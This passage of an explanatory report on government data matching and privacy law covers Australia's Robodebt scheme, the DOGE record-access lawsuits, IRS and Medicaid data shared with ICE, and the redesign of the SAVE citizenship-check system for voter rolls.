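| Correct benefit on that income | A$550 | A$10 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$540 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$7,020 |

The person owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$7,020. Both files are accurate and belong to the right person, so better record linkage would not have helped. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year usually don't. The method was therefore least reliable for the people the agency used it on. The US act of 1988 would have required an official to establish when the person had the income, the one fact that was assumed in the calculation.

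Automation also increased the number of investigations started into such mismatches, from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak. In all, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the money directly from their tax refunds.

In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging would not be consistent with the law. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few people with debts knew they could win. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken.

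In 2020 the government announced refunds and agreed to settle a class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that officials had kept the legal problem from the cabinet when ministers approved the scheme, and had later misled the ombudsman investigating it. The government had forecast savings of about A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

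Holmes made 57 recommendations, including clear legal rules for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted nearly all of them, at least in principle. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken their code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. From 10 December 2026, agencies must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computers to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people.

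The matching has become more precise. Employers now report pay to the tax office each payday, and since December 2020 benefits have depended on when people are paid rather than when they earn the money. The welfare agency can fill in much of a claimant's income from the employer's report, so it has far less need to guess. The remedy for Robodebt was partly to have the two agencies share more detailed records more often. For years the welfare agency had also spread income from individual payslips across benefit periods in a way the law did not allow. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to validate this earlier practice retrospectively.

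### How long each practice lasted

| Practice | Time in use before it stopped | Who stopped it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| German census checks against registers | None | Constitutional Court, 1983 | Registers may feed statistics, but not the reverse |
| Hamburg's police analysis power | None | Constitutional Court, 2023 | No system was in use |
| Hesse's broad precautionary analysis | More than 5 years | Constitutional Court, 2023 | The software, under a revised law |
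| SyRI | About 6 years, after nearly a decade of predecessors | The Hague District Court, 2020 | Linkage through partnerships |
| Robodebt's averaging | More than 4 years | The government, facing a court case | Matching, with more detailed pay data |

Both practices that never started were in Germany, where people may challenge some laws before officials have used them. They need to show that the law could affect them, which is much easier than proving a loss. Amato could sue only after the government had claimed a debt from her. Early challenges also spare judges from shutting down a system that thousands of officials rely on. The Constitutional Court gave Hesse more than seven months to write a new law partly because police there were already using the old one.

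Secrecy made the other cases last longer. Few residents of the neighbourhoods that SyRI searched knew about it, and people who received Robodebt letters could not see the tribunal decisions that would have helped them. Estonia logs exchanges of records between agencies, which gives people a better chance of finding out about them. Knowing helps only if a court or inquiry can act on the information, and the police who run China's integrated platform do not face that check.

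## 2025 and 2026: the order to end information silos and the lawsuits over access

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14158. It renamed a White House technology unit the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that Elon Musk led. DOGE consisted of that White House office and a network of teams inside other agencies, so it was not really a department.

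### What the orders required

The January order gave agency heads 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four people. Agency heads also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", software and computer systems. The stated aim was to modernize federal technology. A second order, on February 26, added the job of reviewing contracts and grants to cut spending.

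Order 14243, signed on March 20 to end "information silos", required agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records, both internally and with one another. Agencies also had to open these records to any federal official whom the president or an agency head designated, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The labor secretary was to have "unfettered access" to unemployment records, and the federal government was to have the same access to data from state programs that receive federal money.

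Unlike section 6103, Order 14243 let the president and agency heads choose who received records. But both orders applied only as far as the law allowed, so an agency still needed a Privacy Act exception to disclose a record without consent.

### The argument for more sharing

The government's best argument is about money. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies reported about $162 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2024. The two figures overlap only partly. An improper payment may be an honest mistake or lack paperwork, and fraud that nobody suspects may not appear in the agencies' total.

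Some of these losses persist because agencies can't see each other's records. In December 2023 the Treasury gained temporary access to Social Security's full file of deaths, and within five months it had prevented or recovered more than $31 million in payments. Musk told Fox News in February 2025 that "these databases don't talk to each other" and called this the biggest vulnerability to fraud, as Rogelberg (2026) reported for *Fortune*.

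The second argument is about replacing old computer systems. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running the systems it already has. Engineers who want to replace an old system need to know how it stores records and which other systems depend on it, which is hard to learn if each office shows them only its own part.

Supporters also argue that fragmented data weakens the state, because officials cannot act on information scattered among offices. The failure to connect the warnings about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab in 2009 is a serious example. The argument also has a constitutional version, close to Senator Long's "It is all one Government." Judge John Bates, who heard the case on the Labor and Health departments, thought the president might have some inherent authority to use the executive branch's own data. He added that Congress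 can restrict sharing between agencies, and had done so in the Privacy Act.

These are good reasons for a fair amount of record linkage. They don't settle who should see identifiable records, or how many. The Treasury's success with the death file required one new recipient, one file and a statute. A computer needs identifiers to match two files, but the people running the match rarely need to browse the files. DOGE's claim to have saved $215 billion doesn't help much in deciding who needs access, since Rogelberg attributes the claimed savings to cancelled contracts and job cuts.

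### How DOGE's staff became insiders

The need-to-know exception covers only employees of the agency that holds the record, so whether it applied depended on who employed DOGE's people. Agencies hired some of them directly and took others on "detail", a temporary loan from another part of the government.

Luke Farritor, a recent hire at the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, began a temporary assignment at HHS on January 21, 2025. On his second day, HHS made him an administrator of its grant payment system, which contains recipients' Social Security numbers. Over the following weeks he gained access to eight more systems with sensitive records.

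| | HHS | Labor Department |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE staff given access | 10 | 3 |
| Sensitive systems opened to them | 19 | 8 |
| Separate grants of access | 55 | 14 |

One of the HHS systems holds Medicare patients' diagnoses and clinical notes. The Labor Department's chief information officer testified that the department had not asked DOGE's staff the usual questions, such as why they needed access, because the answer was "apparent" from the president's orders. Neither department refused a request on the grounds that the staff didn't need the access.

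HHS also gave two DOGE staff members access to the National Directory of New Hires. Other agencies had asked Congress for access, but DOGE's staff did not need to be on the list of authorized users if they counted as HHS employees. The 1988 act was not much of an obstacle either, because the records did not have to leave the department.

Many of DOGE's staff worked for several agencies at once, and one held eight appointments. Someone employed by eight agencies can look at the files of each without any agency disclosing a record to another. Congress wrote the Privacy Act on the assumption that an employee belongs to one agency and that information crosses between agencies only when somebody sends it.

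### Why it was hard to get a court order

Unions, retirees' groups and others began suing in February 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) lists ten cases still pending that September. Because the Privacy Act does not let a court order an agency to stop disclosing records, most plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions.

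That law required the plaintiffs to show a "final" action, such as a settled policy of opening the files. The government replied that there had been only a series of individual decisions. The plaintiffs also had to show that they had no other adequate remedy, and the government pointed to damages under the Privacy Act as one.

They also needed *standing*, which means a concrete injury similar to one that courts have traditionally recognized. The government argued that an official's access to a database of millions does not injure each person in it. To stop the access while a case was under way, plaintiffs needed a preliminary injunction, which required them to show *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that a judgment at the end of the case could not put right. A person could therefore have standing to sue and still be unable to stop the access before the case ended.

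In August 2025 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, vacated an injunction protecting records at the Education Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Judge Julius Richardson doubted that the plaintiffs had standing to sue. He also reasoned that when a plaintiff must win on several independent issues, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances on each. A plaintiff with a 75% chance on each of five issues has about a 24% chance of winning all five.

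The arithmetic is right, but the issues in these cases are probably not independent. A judge who thinks unauthorized access is a real injury is also more likely to think it irreparable, which makes the combined chance higher than 24%. In April 2026, the full Fourth Circuit rejected both the method and the panel's view of standing. It then declined to rehear the case, and the order vacating the injunction took effect, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026).

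### The Social Security case

The Social Security Administration holds bank details, earnings, medical records and family information on nearly everyone in the country. It gave DOGE's team access in February 2025, after a standoff in which career officials resigned. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, temporarily blocked the access on March 20, the day Trump signed the order on silos. She replaced that block with a preliminary injunction on April 17.

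Under the injunction, DOGE staff who had training and background checks could use anonymized data, and could see particular identifiable records if they needed them for a task. DOGE had to delete the identifiable data it already had. On April 30, the Fourth Circuit refused to suspend the injunction.

The Supreme Court suspended it on June 6, in an order with one paragraph of reasoning. The Court listed the four factors that courts weigh, said they favored the government, and let the team see the records "in order for those members to do their work". It did not explain why anonymized data would not be enough. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the dissenters objected that the government had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

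On January 16, 2026, after the appeal had been argued, the agency admitted that it had given Hollander false information. Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), describe the admissions:

- From March 7 to 17, 2025, DOGE staff shared Social Security data through Cloudflare, an outside server that the agency had not authorized. The agency could not establish what they had shared or whether it was still there.
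- One of them emailed the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file that probably held personal details of about 1,000 people, and copied in DOGE staff outside the agency.
- Another signed an agreement to share data with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The agency found no evidence that any data had changed hands.
- Some of the team kept access to personal records after Hollander had ordered it to end.

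The Fourth Circuit ruled on April 10, 2026, and nine of the fifteen judges found that the plaintiffs had standing. Judge Toby Heytens compared the case to a psychiatrist handing a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient is injured even though the janitor works in the same office. The comparison is an answer to the government's point that other employees could already see the records.

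A different majority of nine, which also included Heytens, vacated the injunction. Heytens thought the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, because a court might later award damages or order DOGE's staff to destroy what they had taken. Six of the nine thought the Supreme Court's order settled the matter anyway.

Neither damages nor an order to destroy data looks very reliable as a later remedy. The ruling in Stanmore Cooper's case would probably bar damages for most of the plaintiffs' members, whose only loss is distress. Heytens noted that the plaintiffs had made little effort to explain why damages would be inadequate, so they were partly to blame. An order to destroy data depends on knowing where the copies are, and the agency did not know what was on the Cloudflare server.

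The court also decided the appeal on the facts as Hollander had understood them in April 2025, before the agency corrected its account. Heytens called the agency's later admissions "alarming" but left them for Hollander to consider. In dissent, Judge Robert King argued that this rewarded the government for misleading her. Appeals courts usually consider only the evidence the trial judge had, because they should not fault a judge for ignoring evidence that did not yet exist. That reason is less convincing here, because the events had already happened and the government had misreported them.

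Two whistleblowers have made further allegations that no court has tested. Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, reported that, after the Supreme Court's order, DOGE staff copied a database covering more than 450 million Social Security numbers to a cloud server beyond the agency's oversight. The government's lawyer replied that there was no evidence of a breach. A second whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have kept copies of Social Security databases and planned to share them with a new employer.

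Hollander opened an inquiry on April 14 into whether DOGE had disobeyed her orders. In its *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026), the government asked her to withdraw it because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. She refused in June, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

### What counts as a need

The judges have read the word "need" very differently.

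| Judge or court | Records | What "need" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hollander, April 2025 | Social Security | A particular task that calls for identifiable records |
| Supreme Court, June 2025 | Social Security | No test given |
| Richardson, August 2025 | Education, Treasury and personnel | Broad duties may justify broad access |
| Bates, March 2026 | Labor and Health | Duties that were in force at the time and cover the system in question |
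| Heytens, April 2026 | Social Security | Left undecided |
| King, April 2026, in dissent | Social Security | More than getting the work done faster |
| Cote, October 2026 | Personnel | A credible connection between the records and the person's duties |

Under Richardson's reading, an executive order that makes an employee's duties as broad as "find waste anywhere" also creates the need to see everything. His panel took only the preliminary view that it "appears difficult" to show that such staff lack a need. Still, this reading would weaken the limit most, without any change to the act.

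Bates accepted that an order can create a need for access, then compared the dates of the orders with the dates when HHS gave access. HHS opened its contract-writing system to Farritor on January 29. It said he needed the system to look for waste, fraud and abuse, but the first order to give DOGE that job came four weeks later. HHS opened Medicare records in early March, when the order in force covered contracts and grants but excluded direct assistance to individuals.

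On March 21 HHS gave another member of the team access to records of migrant children who had arrived without their parents. It said he was checking payments to their sponsors, although sponsors support the children at their own expense. Four days later the administration withdrew a rule that had kept sponsors' immigration status from enforcement agencies. Bates noted the timing but did not find that the two events were connected.

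He also doubted that the staff counted as agency "employees". Courts in Washington consider the paperwork, but also who supervises a person's work and whose interests it serves. Bates thought that lending staff between agencies was usually lawful and might be necessary for large projects. But he found it implausible that one person could faithfully serve eight agencies, and some of the loan agreements stated that their purpose was to give the DOGE Service access. Who a person works for is probably the more useful question for a court, because an executive order can expand a person's duties more easily than it can change who directs the work.

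On March 31, 2026, Bates denied both sides judgment on the main claims and ordered HHS to disclose how many agencies each member of its team worked for. He left open whether HHS could show that the access was for modernizing software, though he thought it unlikely. He also dismissed a separate claim that the DOGE Service had exceeded its legal powers.

In July 2026 a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss a suit over access to the Treasury's payment systems and OPM's files. EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE's Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026), a statement from one of the plaintiffs, calls this an important victory. The government must now defend the access, but the court has not yet ruled on whether it was lawful.

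The clearest ruling so far came on October 20, 2026, when Judge Denise Cote in New York held that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's rules on both disclosure and security. Starting in January 2025, OPM had given DOGE access to records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. Cote had issued an injunction in June 2025, when she thought it especially unlikely that DOGE's staff had ever needed administrator access, as Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025) reported.

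The government said that the staff were modernizing OPM's systems. Cote answered that earlier modernization projects had not required such access. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs, quotes her finding that the record "provides no support" for the government's explanation. Rogelberg reports that she said the government's lawyers "barely defend" the legality of what OPM did. The lawyers argued mainly that the case was moot.

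By then many of DOGE's staff had left and OPM had withdrawn their access. Cote had earlier rejected the same argument because OPM could drop its new safeguards once the case ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. Her ruling matters for the next dispute because under it an agency must be able to demonstrate need. It came 21 months late for the records that DOGE's staff had already seen, so the limit weakened there even though the plaintiffs won.

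Cote has yet to decide on a remedy. The plaintiffs want her to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE's staff still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). They have also asked her, in EFF's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), to bar OPM from using a "need to be prepared" for future events as a reason to give employees access to records. If an agency could rely on that need, it could justify almost any access in advance.

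## 2025 and 2026: tax and Medicaid records used for immigration enforcement

The Privacy Act's wording gave judges little help in deciding whether DOGE's staff "needed" the records they saw. Section 6103, the tax-confidentiality rule Congress wrote after Watergate, is much more specific. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed that the IRS would send taxpayers' addresses to ICE under section 6103(i)(2), an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

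### What a valid request must contain

Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), goes through the exception's conditions. The request must come from the head of a federal agency, an agency's inspector general or one of several listed Justice Department officials. It must be in writing and state:

- the taxpayer's name and address;
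- the tax periods that the information concerns;
- the law under which the agency is investigating;
- the specific reasons why the information is, or may be, relevant.

The IRS may send the information only to employees who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or in preparing the resulting case, and they may use it only for that work. If a request meets every condition, the IRS has to comply, and no judge has to approve it.

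Deportation is a civil process, so ICE cannot use this exception simply to find people it wants to deport. The agreement therefore relied on a crime, failing to leave the country after a final order of removal. ICE was to give the date of the removal order for each person it asked about.

### Why addresses get less protection

The tax code gives stronger protection to information that comes from the taxpayer than to information from others. A criminal investigator outside the IRS generally needs a federal judge's order to see the wages a taxpayer reports on her return, which are "taxpayer return information". If her employer reports the same wages to the IRS, the investigator can get the employer's report with a valid written request under section 6103(i)(2).

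An address on a tax return also comes from the taxpayer, so investigators would normally need a judge's order to get it. But in 1978 Congress added a sentence to the exception saying that a taxpayer's "identity", which the code defines as a name, mailing address or taxpayer number, does not count as taxpayer return information under that exception. According to a Senate report from that year, Congress only wanted to clear up confusion about whether the IRS could say whose wages were listed when it sent an investigator an employer's wage report.

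The 2025 dispute was over whether an agency could use that sentence to request only an address. The IRS had long said no, and its manual still stated that "Requests for addresses only are invalid." A 1982 congressional conference report supported this reading, but a Senate committee had assumed in 1981 that the government could use the exception to get the current addresses of people who were breaking the draft law.

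An agency must supply an address to obtain one, which also seems odd. Edwards answered that the agency may want to update an old address or confirm the one it has. The requirement also keeps an agency from asking about people it knows only by name.

### From 1.28 million names to 47,289 addresses

The two sides signed the agreement on April 7, 2025. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026). As written, the agreement followed the statute closely. It required ICE to name the officers working on each investigation, and the IRS to review every request and return any that were incomplete.

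ICE sent the IRS one data file covering about 1.28 million people, and the IRS built an automated procedure to search for them. For most of the people it found, the IRS matched the name and taxpayer number in ICE's file to its own records but did not compare the addresses. The computer checked only that the address field contained five or nine digits, as a stand-in for a ZIP code, so ICE did not have to give a street, a city or even a real ZIP code. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the appeals court's later description of the test as "any random five or nine digits".

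The IRS returned addresses for 47,289 people, about 3.7% of those on the list. It matched 42,695 by name and number and the other 4,594 by a second method.

On February 11, 2026, the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had been defective, with address fields that contained "Unknown Address" or had no street name or number. The IRS estimated that this affected less than 5% of the addresses it had disclosed, or fewer than about 2,400. But two weeks later, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing one of the lawsuits, said that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times, according to *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026).

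The figures differ because the IRS and the judge counted different things. The IRS counted requests in which ICE's address was found to be inadequate. The judge's figure corresponds to all 42,695 matches by name and number, because the IRS released an address for every match without first establishing that ICE had supplied one. Her count fits the statute better, since the IRS has to decide whether a request is valid before it sends anything.

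The Treasury's inspector general for tax, known as TIGTA, also found that the criteria could not match records "accurately and consistently", as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributes the errors to inconsistent formatting in ICE's data and to the IRS's matching rules. The government could argue that skipping the address did little harm, because a name and taxpayer number together are usually better evidence of identity than an address, but these errors weaken that argument.

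TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) also covers security. The IRS had reviewed ICE's safeguards in November 2023 because the Justice Department was already passing some tax information to ICE under an earlier arrangement. FedScoop reported that some of the problems found in that review were still unresolved when the IRS sent the addresses, and that ICE had not submitted a plan to correct them before it signed the new agreement. The IRS could have withheld the addresses for that reason.

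### Two rulings that seem to conflict

Immigrant groups sued over the agreement before anyone had carried it out, and lost. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a small-business group and two unions won their challenge to the IRS's later actions. Both cases reached the D.C. Circuit.

| | *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | February 24, 2026 | September 8, 2026 |
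| What the plaintiffs challenged | The agreement as written | The procedure the IRS used |
| Was it a "final" action that courts can review? | No, because it restated the statute | Yes, because it departed from the agreement |
| Did it comply with section 6103(i)(2)? | Probably | Probably not |
| Result | No injunction | Injunction upheld |

In February the judges ruled that the exception lets the IRS disclose an address by itself if the request is valid. Edwards called the text "crystal clear". He reasoned that an address is part of a taxpayer's identity, and that identity is not taxpayer return information for this purpose. He gave little weight to the IRS's manual because courts now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. He thought the legislative history supported both readings.

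The same opinion contained most of what the plaintiffs in the second case needed. Edwards wrote that "not any random address will suffice". The government's lawyers had told the court that the IRS would not answer a request without an address, but less than two weeks before the decision they admitted that it had done so. Edwards noted the admission but set it aside because the plaintiffs had challenged only the wording of the agreement. He added that the court expected the IRS to keep its word in future.

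In September a panel led by Judge Cornelia Pillard reviewed the requests the IRS had actually answered. She wrote that the procedure broke the law in several ways, "most egregiously" by not requiring a real address (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The two rulings are consistent, since an agency can have the power to answer valid requests and still break the law by answering invalid ones. Judge Patricia Millett joined both decisions.

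The government had relied on the February ruling to argue that there was no final policy for the court to review. At the hearing in May, its lawyer, Jacob Christensen, called the defective disclosures an error in carrying out the policy but agreed that they had not complied with section 6103. Millett told him that the IRS's own admission was "exhibit A", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* (2026). The procedure became reviewable because it did not follow the agreement, which had itself escaped review because it copied the law.

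A second defect was that ICE had listed the same employee on all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a statement by lawmakers who had filed a brief against the sharing. The government argued that an officer can be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". That might be true of one large fraud case, but ICE had described these as separate investigations of separate people. At ten minutes each, they would take one person more than a century of full-time work. The court held that the procedure failed to limit disclosure to the people investigating. *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*, from Public Citizen, whose lawyers lost the February case, mentions a third defect, that ICE could get an address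 without showing why it was relevant.

The government also said that the injunction hindered criminal investigations. Pillard called that "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The objection has some merit, because people who ignore a removal order may be committing a crime, and the IRS may well know where they live. But the IRS can still answer a valid request if it complies strictly with the statute and gives the court advance notice, which it can do under seal. The judges wanted notice because unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The Fourth Circuit had been less willing to assume this about DOGE's access to Social Security records.

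### The addresses ICE already has

Kollar-Kotelly's November 2025 injunction came about three months after the IRS gave ICE the 47,289 addresses, and it binds only the IRS. ICE and DHS are not defendants in the case, so the order does not control what they do with the addresses.

In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, the plaintiffs sued ICE and DHS as well as the IRS. The federal court in Massachusetts refused to issue another injunction against the IRS because one was already in force. But on February 5, 2026, it barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying, sharing or otherwise using the tax information they had received, as the Congressional Research Service reports.

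The order covers almost everything an official might do with an address other than destroying it. It is hard to enforce because ICE had held the file for about six months, and if an agent had already copied an address into a case record, a later reader might not know that it came from the IRS. An order to return or delete the file would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

The government appealed to the First Circuit, which heard the case on October 7, 2026. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could let it seek nearly anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. If an agency can declare a million criminal investigations at once and give the same reason for each, requiring an investigation excludes very few people.

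### How well section 6103 held

The statute stopped the program largely because Congress had specified what a request must contain. A judge can see whether an address field says "Unknown Address", but judges have disagreed for almost two years about what an employee "needs" to see. The government's lawyer could not defend the requests. But the limit had already weakened, and ICE had received people's addresses, before a court enforced it.

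Automation weakened one of the law's main protections, the threat of prison for employees who willfully disclose tax information without authority. Under the 2025 procedure nobody read the individual requests, so no employee had to decide whether to refuse one. Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records" with no way to ensure that each disclosure was lawful. The threat may still deter the officials who design such a system, especially now that the court has told the IRS it is "on notice twice over". But the threat deters far fewer people than it would if clerks had to approve each request.

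Damages are a weak substitute because the people affected would have to sue a government that is trying to deport them, and the law excuses disclosures based on a good-faith misreading of section 6103. At the statutory minimum of $1,000 per disclosure, damages for 42,695 violations would total about $43 million.

Under the February ruling, the IRS could still lawfully send ICE a large number of addresses. If ICE supplies a real address, names the officers who are actually investigating each person and explains why the current address matters, the IRS must comply. If this took an officer two hours per person, the original list would take about 2.6 million hours, or nearly 1,300 officers working for a year. That workload is now a large part of the protection against mass disclosure, and it would shrink if software did the paperwork. Congress could strengthen the limit by amending the exception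 to rule out requests for addresses alone, which is how the IRS used to interpret it, or weaken the limit by dropping the conditions that ICE failed to meet.

A closed list of permitted disclosures also works only if somebody knows what is being disclosed. TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026) found that the IRS could not readily identify all its agreements to share tax data. The lawsuits over ICE began after newspapers reported that DHS was asking for addresses, so an agreement that goes unreported might break the same rules for years without being challenged.

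### Medicaid: a limit that depended on an explanation

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. The states run it and send records on their enrollees to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS. Federal law requires the states to restrict the use of these records to purposes directly connected with running the program. The copy at CMS has no protection as detailed as section 6103.

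In June 2025, CMS gave DHS records on Medicaid enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington State and the District of Columbia. Twenty states sued on July 1. That month, CMS also agreed to let ICE look up personal data on enrollees nationwide, about 79 million people.

On August 12, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco barred HHS from sharing the suing states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and barred DHS from using the data it already had for that purpose. He faulted how the agencies had made their decision, but did not find the sharing unlawful in itself. CMS had long used the records only to run its health programs, and ICE's policy since 2013 had been not to use health-coverage information to find people to deport. Patients and states had relied on those policies, and the agencies dropped them without giving reasons. The injunction was to last until the agencies made a properly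 reasoned decision or the case ended.

CMS published a new policy in November 2025, and on December 29 Chhabria accepted part of it. His order divided the suing states' data as follows, with sharing allowed from January 6, 2026:

| May go to ICE | Still blocked |
|---|---|
| Citizenship and immigration status | Health records and all other Medicaid data |
| Address and phone number | Any data on US citizens |
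| Date of birth | Any data on lawful permanent residents |
| Medicaid number | |

He thought the law clearly allowed agencies to share basic details such as these, and that the agencies had now explained why they wanted them. But he found the policy unclear about what other data they would share and why immigration officers needed it. Both orders were preliminary, and neither protected enrollees in states that had not sued.

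The blocked column matters a good deal to patients, since disclosing a diagnosis can do more harm than disclosing an address. But ICE needs addresses to find people, and the limit on sharing Medicaid addresses lasted less than five months in court. The agencies removed it by writing a better explanation, without a vote in Congress.

The government relied on an immigration law that requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities, on request, the information in their records about noncitizens' identity and location. That law does not provide access to tax records, because section 6103 allows only disclosures that the tax code itself authorizes. Someone who files a tax return and is enrolled in Medicaid may have given the same address to the IRS and CMS. ICE can get that address from CMS as part of a large transfer, but can get it from the IRS only if an officer is investigating that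 person for a crime.

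## 1986 to 2026: the SAVE system, from benefit checks to voter rolls

In 1986 Congress told the immigration service to set up an automated system to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. It became the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program. By September 2026, states had used SAVE to check the citizenship of more than 65 million registered voters, most of whom had probably never dealt with an immigration office. The outcome of the lawsuit over this new use depends on a 1996 law that might override many federal confidentiality rules.

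### One applicant at a time

For nearly four decades, benefits offices entered an applicant's DHS number, such as an alien registration number, into SAVE, which searched for the person mainly in immigration records. The office then decided whether the applicant qualified. Agencies came to use SAVE for more purposes, and a GAO review lists Medicaid, driver's licenses, food and housing aid, and educational programs.

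In 1996 Congress required the immigration service, whose work later passed to DHS, to answer any government agency that asked about a person's citizenship or immigration status "for any purpose authorized by law", a duty that extended beyond benefits. *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Solicitor General Sauer's 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, dates the first voter-check agreements to 2005.

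Election offices rarely used SAVE. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain that DHS charged for each query, accepted only one name at a time and required a DHS number, which election offices seldom have. SAVE also returned nothing on most people born in the United States. States had permission to check voters for twenty years, and the inconvenience was the main reason they ran so few checks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also cites a 2018 warning from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that SAVE "is not a comprehensive list of U.S. citizens".

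### The 2025 redesign

On March 25, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14248, on elections. It required DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking the citizenship of people who were registered or registering to vote. It also required DHS to work with DOGE to compare voter records with immigration databases, and the Social Security Administration to make its databases available to election officials. DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on May 15 and launched the new SAVE a week later.

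| | Before the redesign | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | DHS files and some immigration records from the State and Justice departments | The same, plus Social Security's master file |
| People covered | Mainly immigrants, including naturalized citizens | Almost anyone with a Social Security number |
| Number needed for a search | A DHS number | A Social Security number, or its last four digits |
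| Size of a query | One person | A file of thousands |
| Cost to a state | A fee for each query | Nothing |

DOGE and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, called it "a single, reliable source" for verifying citizenship. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) makes the best case for it, arguing that with clean data there is no need to demand papers from voters, which a bill in Congress would have required. A match that confirms nearly everyone's citizenship in the background is less trouble for voters than having to find a birth certificate.

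DHS's own privacy reviews from July and September 2025 described the redesign as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that shortcomings in Social Security's citizenship data could cause false results. The trial judge's ruling on the system, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026), quotes both reviews. The agencies did not publish the notices the act requires until October 31 and November 12, more than five months after the launch and after opponents had sued.

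### What happens in one query

The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the new system handles a query. Suppose a state election office asks about a woman who got her Social Security number as an immigrant and later became a citizen.

1. The office uploads her name, her date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number, probably in a file with many other voters.
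2. DHS sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own records.
3. Social Security tells DHS whether the number, the name and the birth date each match. It adds whether its records show her as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead, her state or country of birth, and her alien registration number if it has one. Because the office supplied only four digits, it also gives DHS the full nine.
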